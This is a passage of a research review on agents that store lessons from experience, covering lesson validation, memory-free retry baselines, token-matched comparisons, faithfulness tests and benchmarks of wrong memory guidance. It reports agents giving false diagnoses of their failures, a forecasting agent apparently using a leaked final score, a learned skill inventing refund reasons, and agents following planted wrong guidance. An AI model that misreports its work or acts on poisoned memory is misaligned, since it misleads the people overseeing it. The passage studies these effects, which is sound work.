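average gain ≥ 0.03, failure rate ≤ 0.05, and average damage ≤ 0.01

The second condition allows no failures, since one failure in 16 is already 6.25%. If a lesson helps but fails some of the tests, the system may narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it again.

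In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had passed the first condition but failed an average of 22.8% of the tests designed to expose mistakes. A system that tested lessons only where they should help would have stored these 101 as well, more than a quarter of all candidates.

| What decides whether to store a lesson | Stored lessons that later did harm | AppWorld tasks completed |
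|---|---|---|
| All three sets of tests | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| No tests designed to make the lesson fail | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| A language model's judgment instead of an objective check | 9.4% | 74.1% |

The percentage of harmful lessons changes much more than the agent's score, which is another reason not to judge a lesson store by performance alone. The last row suggests that asking a model whether a lesson seems sound is a poor substitute for trying it.

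Passing 16 tests is still limited evidence, because a lesson that fails 17% of the time would pass 16 independent tests about one time in 20. Tang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a version of the method that allows for this uncertainty, but their main experiments use the simple thresholds above. The guarantee also covers only situations like the tests, so its usefulness depends on how well the tests represent what the agent will meet later.

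The method also takes a lot of computing time. Forty tests with and without the lesson require 80 runs, unless the system can reuse old results. If each run took as long as AutoSci's 27.3-hour GPU project, testing one lesson would take about 91 days. The method also needs an objective way to check each result, which is rarely available for judgments such as which research question is worth pursuing.

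*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that takes fewer resources. Its agent forecasts real events, such as the results of sports matches, and learns how accurate each forecast was once the outcome is known. It writes candidate lessons from its worst forecasts, repeats each forecast with the new lesson, and stores the lesson only if the forecast improves. It also makes every forecast with and without its stored lessons, then gives those lessons more weight in later searches if they improved the forecast and less if they made it worse.

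Over ten weeks, the agent's average Brier score (a measure of squared forecast error, where lower is better) was 0.19 without lessons, 0.17 with lessons whose weights were fixed, and 0.14 with the full system. The weights also reduced the influence of at least one bad lesson, which advised looking up what a speaker had said when the task was to predict the outcome of the speech. The system has to make each forecast at least twice. Zhang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it also needs detailed feedback and may be slow to accept subtle lessons.

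Testing a lesson on the forecast that produced it is also a weak check of whether the lesson is true. After a favourite loses, the advice to rely less on betting odds will improve the forecast for that match, whether or not it is good advice in general. The system jointly changes the weights of all the lessons it used for a forecast, so a false lesson can gain weight because it was used with a good one.

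An example from Zhang, Wu and colleagues shows how the comparison can credit lessons for a success that had another cause. Without lessons, the agent gave Pittsburgh a 65% chance of beating Cincinnati in an American football game. With lessons about checking the schedule and relying less on early odds, it gave Cincinnati a 55% chance. Cincinnati won, and the system increased the weights of those lessons. But the agent had apparently seen the final score. Its search had returned pages confirming that the game was over, and its reasoning mentioned a 33–31 victory, even though the researchers had restricted the search by date to prevent such leaks.

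## How much of the improvement comes from the stored lessons?

An agent that retries a failed task with notes has two advantages, the notes and another attempt. The other attempt can be enough by itself. If the research agent from the earlier example simply repeats its diverged training run, the data may arrive in a different order and the run may finish without any lesson. Reflexion's 11-point lead over GPT-4 on HumanEval mixes the two advantages. Separating them requires a comparison with *memory-free retry*, in which a third agent gets the same number of attempts but carries nothing over from its failures.

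### Dividing the gain

With results from all three agents, one can calculate the share of the improvement that is due to the store:

share = (success with store − success with memory-free retry) / (success with store − success on the first attempt)

The notes' share of the improvement is the part that retrying alone doesn't achieve, divided by the total improvement over the first attempt. A share of 1 means that retrying without notes brought no improvement. A share of 0 means that it worked as well as retrying with notes, and a negative share means that it worked better.

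In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared five versions of a GPT-4o-mini agent on two of Reflexion's original benchmarks. The agent had up to six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and up to five at each of 100 HotpotQA questions. All five versions shared the same first attempt, so a lucky start couldn't favour one of them. One version saw its reflections before every retry, and another never saw any. The other three wrote reflections after each failure, but software randomly hid them before 25%, 50% or 75% of retries.

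On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76 tasks on the first attempt. Memory-free retries brought the total to 100. With reflections always shown it was 102, and with reflections hidden a quarter of the time it was 109. Bai and colleagues don't calculate shares, but they follow from these counts:

always shown: (102 − 100) / (102 − 76) = 2/26, or about 8%

hidden a quarter of the time: (109 − 100) / (109 − 76) = 9/33, or about 27%

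On HotpotQA, the agent answered 36 questions correctly at first, 50 after retries without memory, and 49 with reflections always shown. The improvement with reflections was 13 questions, one fewer than with memory-free retries, so the stored lessons' share of that improvement was −1/13, or about −8%.

All three shares are very uncertain. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the memory-free agent missed, and missed 13 that the memory-free agent solved. If the notes made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 85% of the time. Bai and colleagues give a 95% interval of −2.2 to +15.7 percentage points for the advantage over memory-free retry when reflections are hidden a quarter of the time. On HotpotQA, the interval for reflections always shown is −5 to +3 points. None of these results rules out a share of zero. Hiding reflections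 a quarter of the time does not reliably help either, since that setting scored lowest of the five on HotpotQA, at 45%.

The share also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. On ALFWorld, it changes as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved without reflections | Tasks solved with reflections always shown | Share due to reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 92 | 38% |
| 3 | 90 | 102 | 46% |
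| 4 | 95 | 102 | 27% |
| 5 | 96 | 102 | 23% |
| 6 | 100 | 102 | 8% |

The agent with reflections solved its last new task on the third attempt, while the agent without them kept solving new tasks and almost caught up. If the comparison had stopped after three attempts, the notes would have appeared to account for nearly half of the improvement. The early lead, about 9 points at its largest, would matter to someone who pays for every attempt. The evidence that reflections help the agent solve tasks sooner is also a little stronger than the evidence that they help it solve more tasks. Averaged over all six attempts, the version with reflections hidden a quarter of the time led memory-free retry by 7.1 points (interval 0.9 to 13.3).

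Part of the early advantage probably comes from less repetition. In the versions with randomly hidden notes, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 38% of later ALFWorld attempts when it couldn't see its reflections, and in 11% when it could. Across all five versions, none of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, and only 137 of the 704 attempts that changed something did, so getting the agent to do something different is often not enough. A reflection can also keep the agent relying on one account of the failure for all its remaining attempts. That would explain why the agent with notes stopped improving so early, though Bai and colleagues didn't test this directly.

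### Three newer models

In their main comparison, Bai and colleagues used three newer but fairly small models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of short browser tasks. They gave each agent up to six attempts at each of 100 WebShop goals and 640 MiniWoB cases. They tested Reflexion, along with versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE that they had adapted to learn only from failures at the current case.

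| Model and environment | First attempt | Memory-free retry | Reflexion | Adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet | Adapted ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 75.5% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 61.7% | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 62.3% | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 39% | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
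| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 28% | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 33% | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

Reflexion beat memory-free retry in four of the six settings, the adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet in two and the adapted ACE in five. Most of the differences are small. Of the 18 comparisons, four have a 95% interval entirely above zero and two entirely below it. Reflexion had the clearest gain, 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25). The adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet had the clearest loss, 11 points with GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop (−19 to −3). Bai and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the six intervals that exclude zero could be due to chance.

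For Reflexion, the share due to the notes is 12%, 14% and −7% on MiniWoB, in the order of the table, and 50%, 59% and −31% on WebShop. It is therefore hard to speak of *the* contribution of reflection, even for one method. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, the agent did worse with reflections in both environments. One can see the reason for the difference between environments by rearranging the formula:

share = 1 − (gain from retrying alone) / (gain with store)

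On MiniWoB, retrying alone solved about half of the cases that had failed at first, which left little room for the notes to improve results. On WebShop, retrying alone solved only 6 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 61 failures.

In the WebShop tests, Bai and colleagues gave every agent the same number of attempts but did not equalize tokens. GPT-5.4 nano used about 78,500 tokens per goal with Reflexion, compared with 21,700 for memory-free retry. It also took about six actions per attempt instead of fewer than four. Some of the 16-point gain may come from looking at more products before buying, which a fixed instruction to browse longer might also achieve.

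Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE were built to accumulate lessons and apply them to different tasks. This experiment doesn't test that either, because Bai and colleagues reset the memory after every case. On MiniWoB, each retry used a new version of the same kind of task, so the notes had to carry over a little, but only within one case.

Bai and colleagues propose VEX², a method that asks a model to list several possible plans after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. In one WebShop case, the agent bought the right shade of foundation but the wrong product. VEX² kept the shade, assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin and two to checking the first product again, and ruled out repeating the purchase. The agent succeeded on its next try. With Reflexion, it went back to the first product on attempts three to six and never succeeded.

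VEX² beat memory-free retry in all six settings, and the stored lessons' share of the improvement ranged from 7% to 73%, though both intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. These results give some support to the idea that notes help more when they leave several explanations open. Still, the same people designed the method and the test, and VEX² used 1.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as memory-free retry.

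### When retrying achieves almost nothing

On some tasks, retrying without memory helps little. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), three open models retried up to 231 long tasks. Retrying without memory raised success by only 2.0 to 2.7 points, whereas retrying with helpful memory raised it by 19.7 to 31.2 points. Memory therefore accounts for about 90% of the gain for each model. The memory results show what good lessons can add, because they include only memory that the paper classes as helpful. An agent's own store usually contains bad lessons too.

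Retries also contributed little in *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026). They added 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points in the groups with persistent memory, whose final success rates ranged from 36.5% to 57.8%, so the differences between those groups must come mostly from something else. But the agents retried only 11% to 35% of their failures, so the study doesn't show how much retrying every failure would have helped.

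Sometimes neither notes nor retries help, so the share of improvement that comes from the notes is undefined. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games played through screenshots and mouse clicks. In the game Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving screws into a few empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole, and the level is lost once no hole is free, but the game doesn't show that it is lost. The researchers took 24 failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and restarted each board three times. The agent had no record of the failed attempt in one retry, its full history in another, and its own summary of the failure in the third.

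None of these 72 retries completed the level, and neither did another 54 in a repeat with three models. Of the retries, 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt. The problem of false diagnosis appeared again here, in a recent model. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed the execution or missing observations, such as a click that had not registered, and never mentioned that the free holes had run out. In 15 of them, it even advised resuming the failed attempt.

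Since the retries without notes also failed, the experiment can't show whether an accurate note would have been enough. A separate experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggests it might have helped somewhat. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card with the correct rules of each game, which raised the proportion of rules it could state from 43% to 88%. The proportion of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%, because the agent still had to plan several moves ahead.

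Notes in the prompt also tell the agent that an earlier attempt failed, and this alone might change how it works. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents fixing real Python bugs, therefore includes retries in which the agent is told only that the earlier attempt failed. For the larger model, the results don't rule out that this notice alone has an effect. Swapping a lesson's content while keeping its place in the prompt is another way to separate the effect of the content from that of the notice.

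The bug-fixing study does not settle how much failure memory helps, since its intervals for the effect range from a small harm to a gain of about 19 points over a baseline of 29.8%. It is more informative about the form of the memory. On the selected tests, a written lesson did no better than the transcript of the failed attempt, and the two 95% intervals for its advantage had upper ends of 4.9 and 8.2 points. On the full test suites, the lesson did slightly better. An overseer may prefer the lesson because it is shorter, but the study provides little evidence that writing it made the agent better at repairs.

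### The same tokens spent on more steps

The retries discussed so far are all second attempts at the same task. A store that grows over many tasks needs a different comparison, because the agent uses tokens to write and read lessons on every task, including those it would have solved without them. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ask what an agent could achieve by using those tokens to act instead.

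The study tested three methods on four WebArena domains: a shop, a discussion forum, a shop's administration panel and a site for software projects. Agent Workflow Memory writes routines in ordinary language, Agent Skill Induction writes Python functions, and ReasoningBank writes pieces of advice. Each agent worked through the tasks in order and could take up to 10 steps per task. The budget-matched baseline had no stored lessons but could take up to 15 steps per task, and a simple program removed duplicated text from the pages it read.

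| Model | Extra steps, no store | Agent Workflow Memory | Agent Skill Induction | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% (74,000 tokens) | 39.3% (99,000) | 41.0% (107,000) | 39.3% (83,000) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% (90,000 tokens) | 27.0% (89,000) | 29.0% (100,000) | 24.6% (81,000) |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% (96,000 tokens) | 38.0% (115,000) | 40.2% (126,000) | 37.0% (102,000) |

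The agent with extra steps beat all three methods in every domain with every model, except for a tie with Agent Workflow Memory on the forum using Gemini 3 Flash. Even there, Agent Workflow Memory used more tokens.

With Gemini 3 Flash, the stores didn't help even when the agents had equal numbers of steps. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran the agent with no store, limiting it to ten steps and leaving duplicated text in. Its results in the four domains average 41.4%, weighted by the number of tasks, which is slightly above all three memory methods. The comparison with ReasoningBank is less controlled because ReasoningBank ran on its own code with different prompts.

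This conflicts with ReasoningBank's original results, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 8.3 points on WebArena. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation abilities that older memory systems supplied. Differences in the software and the evaluation could also contribute to the conflict. The gap between the extra-step agent and the memory methods was widest with GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of the three models, possibly because it wrote worse lessons and was less able to ignore them.

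The agent uses most of the extra tokens while working on the task, which is easy to overlook. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, Agent Workflow Memory used only about 6,000 tokens per task to write and retrieve its routines. But the agent itself used about 64,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for the plain ten-step agent. Retrieved text goes into the prompt again at every step, so even a lesson that took very little work to write can add many tokens over a whole task.

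Many of the lessons were also based on mistaken verdicts about whether an attempt had succeeded. With Gemini 3 Flash, Agent Workflow Memory wrote 49.5% of its shopping routines from attempts that had failed. In ReasoningBank's shopping memory, 52.9% of the attempts marked as successes were failures. On the forum, only about 11% of Agent Workflow Memory's routines came from failures, and this was its best domain relative to the baseline. This single association fits the idea that mistaken verdicts limited how much the stored lessons helped, but it doesn't prove it.

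Agent Skill Induction tested its functions before saving them, but many faulty ones still passed. If a function failed immediately and the agent then finished the task without it, the system could still count the test as passed. This happened in 69% of such failures on the shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. Some functions also kept details of the task that produced them. One fills in refund requests by saying that the item broke after three days, whatever the customer's real reason.

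A true routine could also do harm. When asked to buy the highest-rated ceiling light in a certain price range, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory retrieved a routine for sorting the products and clicking on the first. It bought the wrong lamp because the routine didn't account for ties in the ratings or for the price. The agent without a memory store checked for ties and checked the price.

The budgets match only approximately, because Hajimiri and colleagues couldn't fix the number of tokens in advance and limited steps instead. With GPT-5.4-mini, the extra-step agent used slightly more tokens than Agent Workflow Memory and about 11% more than ReasoningBank, so that row is weaker evidence than the other two. Removing duplicated text doesn't explain the result, since the 15-step agent with Gemini 3 Flash averages about 45% when the duplicates are left in. The order stayed nearly the same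 when agents had 15 steps with a store and 20 without one, though Agent Skill Induction moved ahead by only 0.2 points in one of the three domains tested.

Hajimiri and colleagues ran everything three times, which showed how much scores change by chance. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReasoningBank's success rates on the shopping tasks were 21.9%, 27.8% and 29.4%. Results on individual tasks can vary widely even when the average is stable. With Gemini 3 Flash, the extra-step agent solved 48% of the shopping tasks on average, but it solved 54% at least once and only 42% in all three runs. Success on about one task in eight therefore depended on chance. Earlier papers typically report one run per method, so a gain of two or three points could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

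These results mainly concern self-contained tasks, where an agent seldom needs to remember earlier ones. In a smaller test on routine office tasks in business software, ReasoningBank and the extra-step agent tied at 55.6%. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that stores may help more in long deployments or where later tasks depend on earlier ones. Their comparison also covers only stores the agent builds as it works. A library built once and used thousands of times would spread the effort of building it over many tasks.

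### Does a stronger agent gain less?

If newer models already know much of what a store could teach them, memory should help weaker agents most. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on 99 bug-fixing tasks in code repositories. The store was a fixed pool of 300 solved trajectories from the benchmark. A model condensed each one into a document of about 270 tokens on how to locate, understand, fix and check the bug. The agent received one of these documents at the start. In the full system, it also saw the edits from the old trajectory, at most once and only after its own fix had failed a test.

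| Model | No memory | Short document | Full system | Document from the task labelled as related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

The numbers are tasks solved out of 99. With the short document, the three weaker models solved more tasks and the two strongest solved several fewer. Poor retrieval probably wasn't the main reason, since the strongest models also solved fewer tasks when the researchers supplied the document that the benchmark labels as related (last column). Chen and colleagues think that guidance that helps a middling agent get oriented can displace the reasoning of an agent that would have found the bug by itself.

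The pattern is plausible, but each figure in the table comes from a single run. In three runs without memory, Sonnet 4.5 solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks, so differences of one to four tasks could be noise. The drop from 47 to 39 for Opus 4.8 is less likely to be noise. Over three runs, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 27.6% with the full system and 24.9% without memory, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). The full system also cost 17% less, so extra computing can't explain any gain.

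The form of the memory also seemed to matter. When Sonnet 4.5 received a summary or a raw trajectory instead of the short document, it solved 22 to 24 tasks, about as many as without memory, even when the researchers gave it the related trajectory. The raw version also raised the cost per task by about 70%.

In other studies, strong models benefited from stored text. ACE raised GPT-5.1's score on the easier AppWorld tasks by 11.6 points, and skills written by human experts raised Opus 4.7's score on SkillsBench by 18.2 points. But the SkillsBench gain comes from expert knowledge rather than the agent's own experience, and neither result includes a baseline that uses the same number of tokens for more steps or attempts.

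The results may conflict because a store helps a strong agent when it contains something the agent couldn't easily work out during the task. AppWorld's simulated apps have their own rules, such as where to find a list of roommates, and an agent that hasn't used them must discover these by trial and error. But a capable agent can usually find the cause of a bug in a code repository by reading the code. No experiment described here varies how hard the stored information is to work out while holding the model and the budget constant.

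Such experiments are feasible with strong models. *Hippo* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena with and without a store, using eight attempts per task, and the agent made only 13.8% more model calls with the store. A developer who reports a gain from memory can therefore also run the agent without it and report the result.

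## Does the agent act on what its lessons say?

An agent that does worse without its lesson store may not have been using what the lessons said, because having any text there could have helped. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured experience faithfulness by keeping the block of text in place and changing its words. They did this across 13 models and nine benchmarks.

### Changing the words but keeping the block

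They tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, in which a team of agents shares one store. Four of the nine benchmarks consist of factual or scientific questions, two consist of math problems, and the other three are ALFWorld, WebArena and WebShop. The table shows what their changes would do to the lesson and trajectory from the diverged training run.

| Change | Which text changes | What the agent would see |
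|---|---|---|
| Empty | Trajectories or lessons | A heading about past experience with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Trajectories | The steps of the training run in random order |
| Irrelevant | Trajectories or lessons | A remark such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" instead of advice about learning rates |
| Corrupt | Lessons | The advice with error tags in place of some words |
| Filler | Lessons | Rows of symbols instead of the advice |

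They also removed the trajectories or the lessons completely, including the heading.

Changing the raw trajectories often reduced task success sharply. With Qwen3-235B, replacing G-Memory's reference examples with trajectories from unrelated tasks cut its success rate on the 134 ALFWorld tasks from 78.4% to 47.8%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own past trajectories cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

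Changing the lessons usually had little effect on agents' scores. When symbols replaced G-Memory's lessons, the Qwen3-235B agents still completed 77.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, one task fewer than with the original lessons. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL scored 53% on HotpotQA with its real rules and between 47% and 56% with the altered versions. Larger models were no more sensitive to their lessons than smaller ones, at least among the six Qwen3 models Zhao and colleagues compared. In ExpeL each model writes its own rules, so the larger models presumably had better rules.

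The lessons might have had little effect because the agents also received trajectories. ReasoningBank is therefore the most informative case, because its agent received only lessons in this experiment. Removing them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four kinds of WebArena site. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, had almost no effect and sometimes raised success slightly. These changes also had little effect on Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

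An overseer who deleted ReasoningBank's lessons and saw success fall could easily conclude that the advice had been helping, although rows of symbols would have done about as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may respond to the presence or style of the block. Another conjecture is that ReasoningBank's instruction to discuss the entries at each step helps, since stopping to think could be useful even if the entries are meaningless.

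### How much these tests can establish

Zhao and colleagues give no error margins, which matters more for the lessons than for the trajectories. The trajectory result, a loss of 41 tasks out of 134, is far too large to be chance. But the shopping part of WebArena has 187 tasks, and two runs of an agent with a 45% success rate could easily differ by 10 points if their outcomes were independent. Gemini 2.5 Flash originally gained only 8.3 points from ReasoningBank, so on a single site the agent could lose the entire benefit of its lessons and the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

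Results on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, suggest how noisy these scores are. With Qwen3-14B, ExpeL answered 37 of 100 questions correctly with its real rules, 34 with an empty rules section and 44 with symbols instead of rules. Neither the empty section nor the symbols contain any advice, so scores can differ by ten questions even without lessons.

The consistency of the ReasoningBank results partly makes up for this. Four models on four kinds of site give 16 comparisons for each change, and a large effect of content should have shown up in most of them. The lessons' wording probably had a small average effect on success, though the results don't show that it had none.

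The ExpeL results are weaker evidence that agents ignore what lessons mean. Removing ExpeL's rules barely changed its scores, so damaging the rules couldn't have lowered them much either. This suggests that the rules added little beyond what the trajectories already provided, which is different from the agent ignoring the rules' meaning. In ExpeL's original experiments, which used the older GPT-3.5, the rules helped more on HotpotQA.

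The "corrupt" change is also fairly mild. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, most of each sentence is intact and a person can still understand the advice. This test would count an agent as unfaithful even if it read the damaged rule and followed it.

The changes to trajectories and lessons also differ in severity. A shuffled trajectory can teach the agent a wrong sequence of actions, whereas a row of symbols in place of a lesson teaches it nothing. Trajectories also show which commands the environment accepts, which may explain some of the drop in performance on ALFWorld. In the retrieval version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, earlier answers normally reach the model through the curator's document, so changing those answers may have changed the lessons too.

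A more basic problem is that these tests measure success, while experience faithfulness concerns behaviour. Suppose the lessons make an agent succeed on 10 of 100 tasks that it would otherwise fail, and fail on 10 others that it would otherwise complete. Replacing the lessons with symbols would undo both effects and leave the success rate unchanged, even though their content had decided the outcome of 20 tasks. Some of the failures Zhao and colleagues describe suggest that agents do follow lessons in harmful ways.

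### Three possible causes

They first blame the lessons themselves, which are often vague or don't fit the situation. They examined WebArena tasks where ReasoningBank's agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types: the agent drifted from the user's goal, relied on outdated assumptions about the site, or jumped to a conclusion without checking. With Qwen3-32B, drifting from the goal accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the site. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the failures were spread more evenly across the three types.

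In one example, a user asks how much money to expect back for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons recalls advice not to open an order's details if the total is already visible, and it reports $2,126.32 from the list of orders. The agent without lessons opens the details of a cancelled order and reports $365.42. The evaluation counts only $365.42 as correct.

That verdict looks wrong. Another example in the same paper shows an order with the same number and total, placed in May 2023, so it can't be the order cancelled in 2022. Although the case is therefore poor evidence that the lesson did harm, it still gives good reason to think the agent read a specific piece of advice and acted on it, which doesn't fit the simple account that agents ignore their lessons.

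The second proposed cause is that the model gives too much weight to the current attempt. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of ExpeL's prompt influenced what the model wrote next. In simplified form, the score they used is:

influence of a section = average over its tokens of ‖∂loss / ∂embedding‖

The loss is higher when the model assigned its own output a lower probability, and the score reflects how much the loss would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. On ALFWorld, the lessons scored consistently low, past trajectories scored moderately, and the current trajectory scored highest in the model's later layers.

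But they calculated the score just before the agent's final action, when a general lesson may already have had its effect. For instance, once the agent has followed an ExpeL rule and gone to the stove to look for a pan, the visit is part of the current trajectory, and the model no longer needs the rule. A lesson could therefore score low even if it strongly influenced the agent's earlier actions.

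The remaining cause is that models can already do many of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on 100 questions each from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Range with altered trajectories | Range with altered lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
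| Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

Neither kind of experience made a clear difference, which fits the idea that stored experience helps mainly when it contains something the agent couldn't easily work out. Nearly half of the nine benchmarks test question answering, so the choice of tasks could explain part of the overall pattern. But it can't explain the ReasoningBank results on WebArena, where removing the lessons lowered success.

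### Notes the agent can't do without

Other experiments show that an agent can depend heavily on what it has written. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on long tasks in shopping, coding, research and machine learning. These tasks can outgrow the context window, so the software clears it during the task. The agent can save notes in files before the window is cleared and read them afterwards.

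To test whether the notes mattered, Luo and colleagues made three copies of a run immediately after the context window was first cleared. They left the note files unchanged in one copy, blanked them in another, and in the third replaced them with notes of similar length from a different task of the same kind. All three copies had the same task state, model and remaining budget. Blanking the files lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and using another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. Both changes lowered success in all four kinds of task, and the largest drop was 29.4 points, from blanking the notes in the shopping tasks.

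The agent wrote these notes during the same task in which it used them. In the shopping tasks, for example, it has to keep track of customer requirements and previous purchases when it can no longer see the earlier sessions. Such notes are mostly facts about work in progress. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can rely on its own text when it has no other access to the information, but it provides little evidence about whether agents act on lessons in judgment.

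Luo and colleagues report no error margins for these drops. Notes from another task caused a smaller drop than blank notes, which is slightly surprising because wrong notes could have misled the agent. The difference may be noise, or the agent may have noticed that the notes didn't match its task and ignored them.

Comparisons between memory designs also suggest that the content of lessons from earlier tasks matters. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMMemo, in which a model writes and tests programs that decide what an agent stores and retrieves. The researchers compared it with other designs on two benchmarks of website tasks, WebVoyager and Mind2Web, using the same model (Qwen3-VL-32B) and the same limit on retrieved material for every agent.

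| Memory design | WebVoyager | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| G-Memory | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| Past trajectories | 43.9% | 15.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 45.4% | 19.2% |
| AutoMMemo | 51.8% | 45.3% |

Averaged over three runs, AutoMMemo more than doubled success on Mind2Web, while the other three designs lowered it. This suggests that adding just any text about past experience is not enough to help. The comparison is less direct than swapping one lesson for another, because the designs also differ in text length and layout, and some supply images.

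ReasoningBank's lessons also did at least as well as past trajectories on both benchmarks. Trajectories are therefore not always more useful, even though Zhao and colleagues found that agents are more sensitive to them.

### Following plausible but wrong guidance

*The Compliance Trap* tests what happens when an agent's memory contains specific advice that is wrong for the task.

One WebArena task is to add a product review. The helpful guidance is to open the product's page, scroll to the reviews and click on "Write a Review". The wrong guidance is to go to a "My Reviews" section in the account dashboard and avoid the product page. Both mention believable parts of the site, and across the tasks the helpful and wrong versions have almost the same average length. As a control, the agent sometimes receives correct guidance for a different task on the same site, such as changing a shipping address.

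On up to 77 WebArena tasks, the five models' first action followed the wrong guidance in 63% to 72% of cases, according to another model that compared the actions. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed the wrong guidance, its success rate was 23.5%, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without memory. For Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest of the five, success fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%. Success fell more for stronger agents partly because their success rates without memory were higher.

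The researchers picked these 77 tasks because guidance had changed the result for at least one of two Qwen models, so the effects are probably larger than on ordinary tasks. They therefore built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 longer browser tasks that they did not select this way. Each task includes a tempting wrong route.

| Model | Success without guidance | Change with helpful guidance | Change with wrong guidance | Change with another task's guidance |
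|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 points | −9.5 points | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 points | −21.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 points | −10.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 points | −26.0 points | −1.7 points |

Content clearly matters here, since the passages share a format and differ only in their advice. Guidance from another task had almost no effect. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, however, irrelevant text gave most of the benefit of ReasoningBank's lessons. The benefit of adding any block of text may therefore depend on ReasoningBank's prompt, or it may be partly noise.

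The researchers wrote the WebArena passages by hand. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the MemTrapBench passages from the task specifications, and people reviewed them. No agent learned this guidance from experience, and its writers knew how to solve each task, whereas an agent reflecting on a failure usually does not.

In one of the four groups of tasks, the helpful guidance included a value that the agent needed and could rarely find without it. With Qwen3.5-27B, success in that group rose from 1.8% to 75.5%. The published figures imply that this group accounts for about half to two-thirds of each model's total gain, which helps explain why helpful guidance added so much more than the two or three points from a plain retry.

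Memories that a model generated from earlier attempts had a much smaller average effect. On 684 WebArena tasks, they lowered success by 1.9 points with Qwen3.5-9B and raised it by 1.7 points with Qwen3.5-27B. These averages don't show whether the agents ignored the memories or followed good and bad ones equally readily.

Warning the agent to verify guidance before acting on it was only a partial remedy. On MemTrapBench, the warning reduced the harm from wrong guidance by 17.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful guidance by 11.0 points. It made the agent less willing to follow guidance in general. An overseer can't assume that an agent will notice a false lesson just because its prompt tells it to check.

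### Deleting a lesson and rewriting it are different tests

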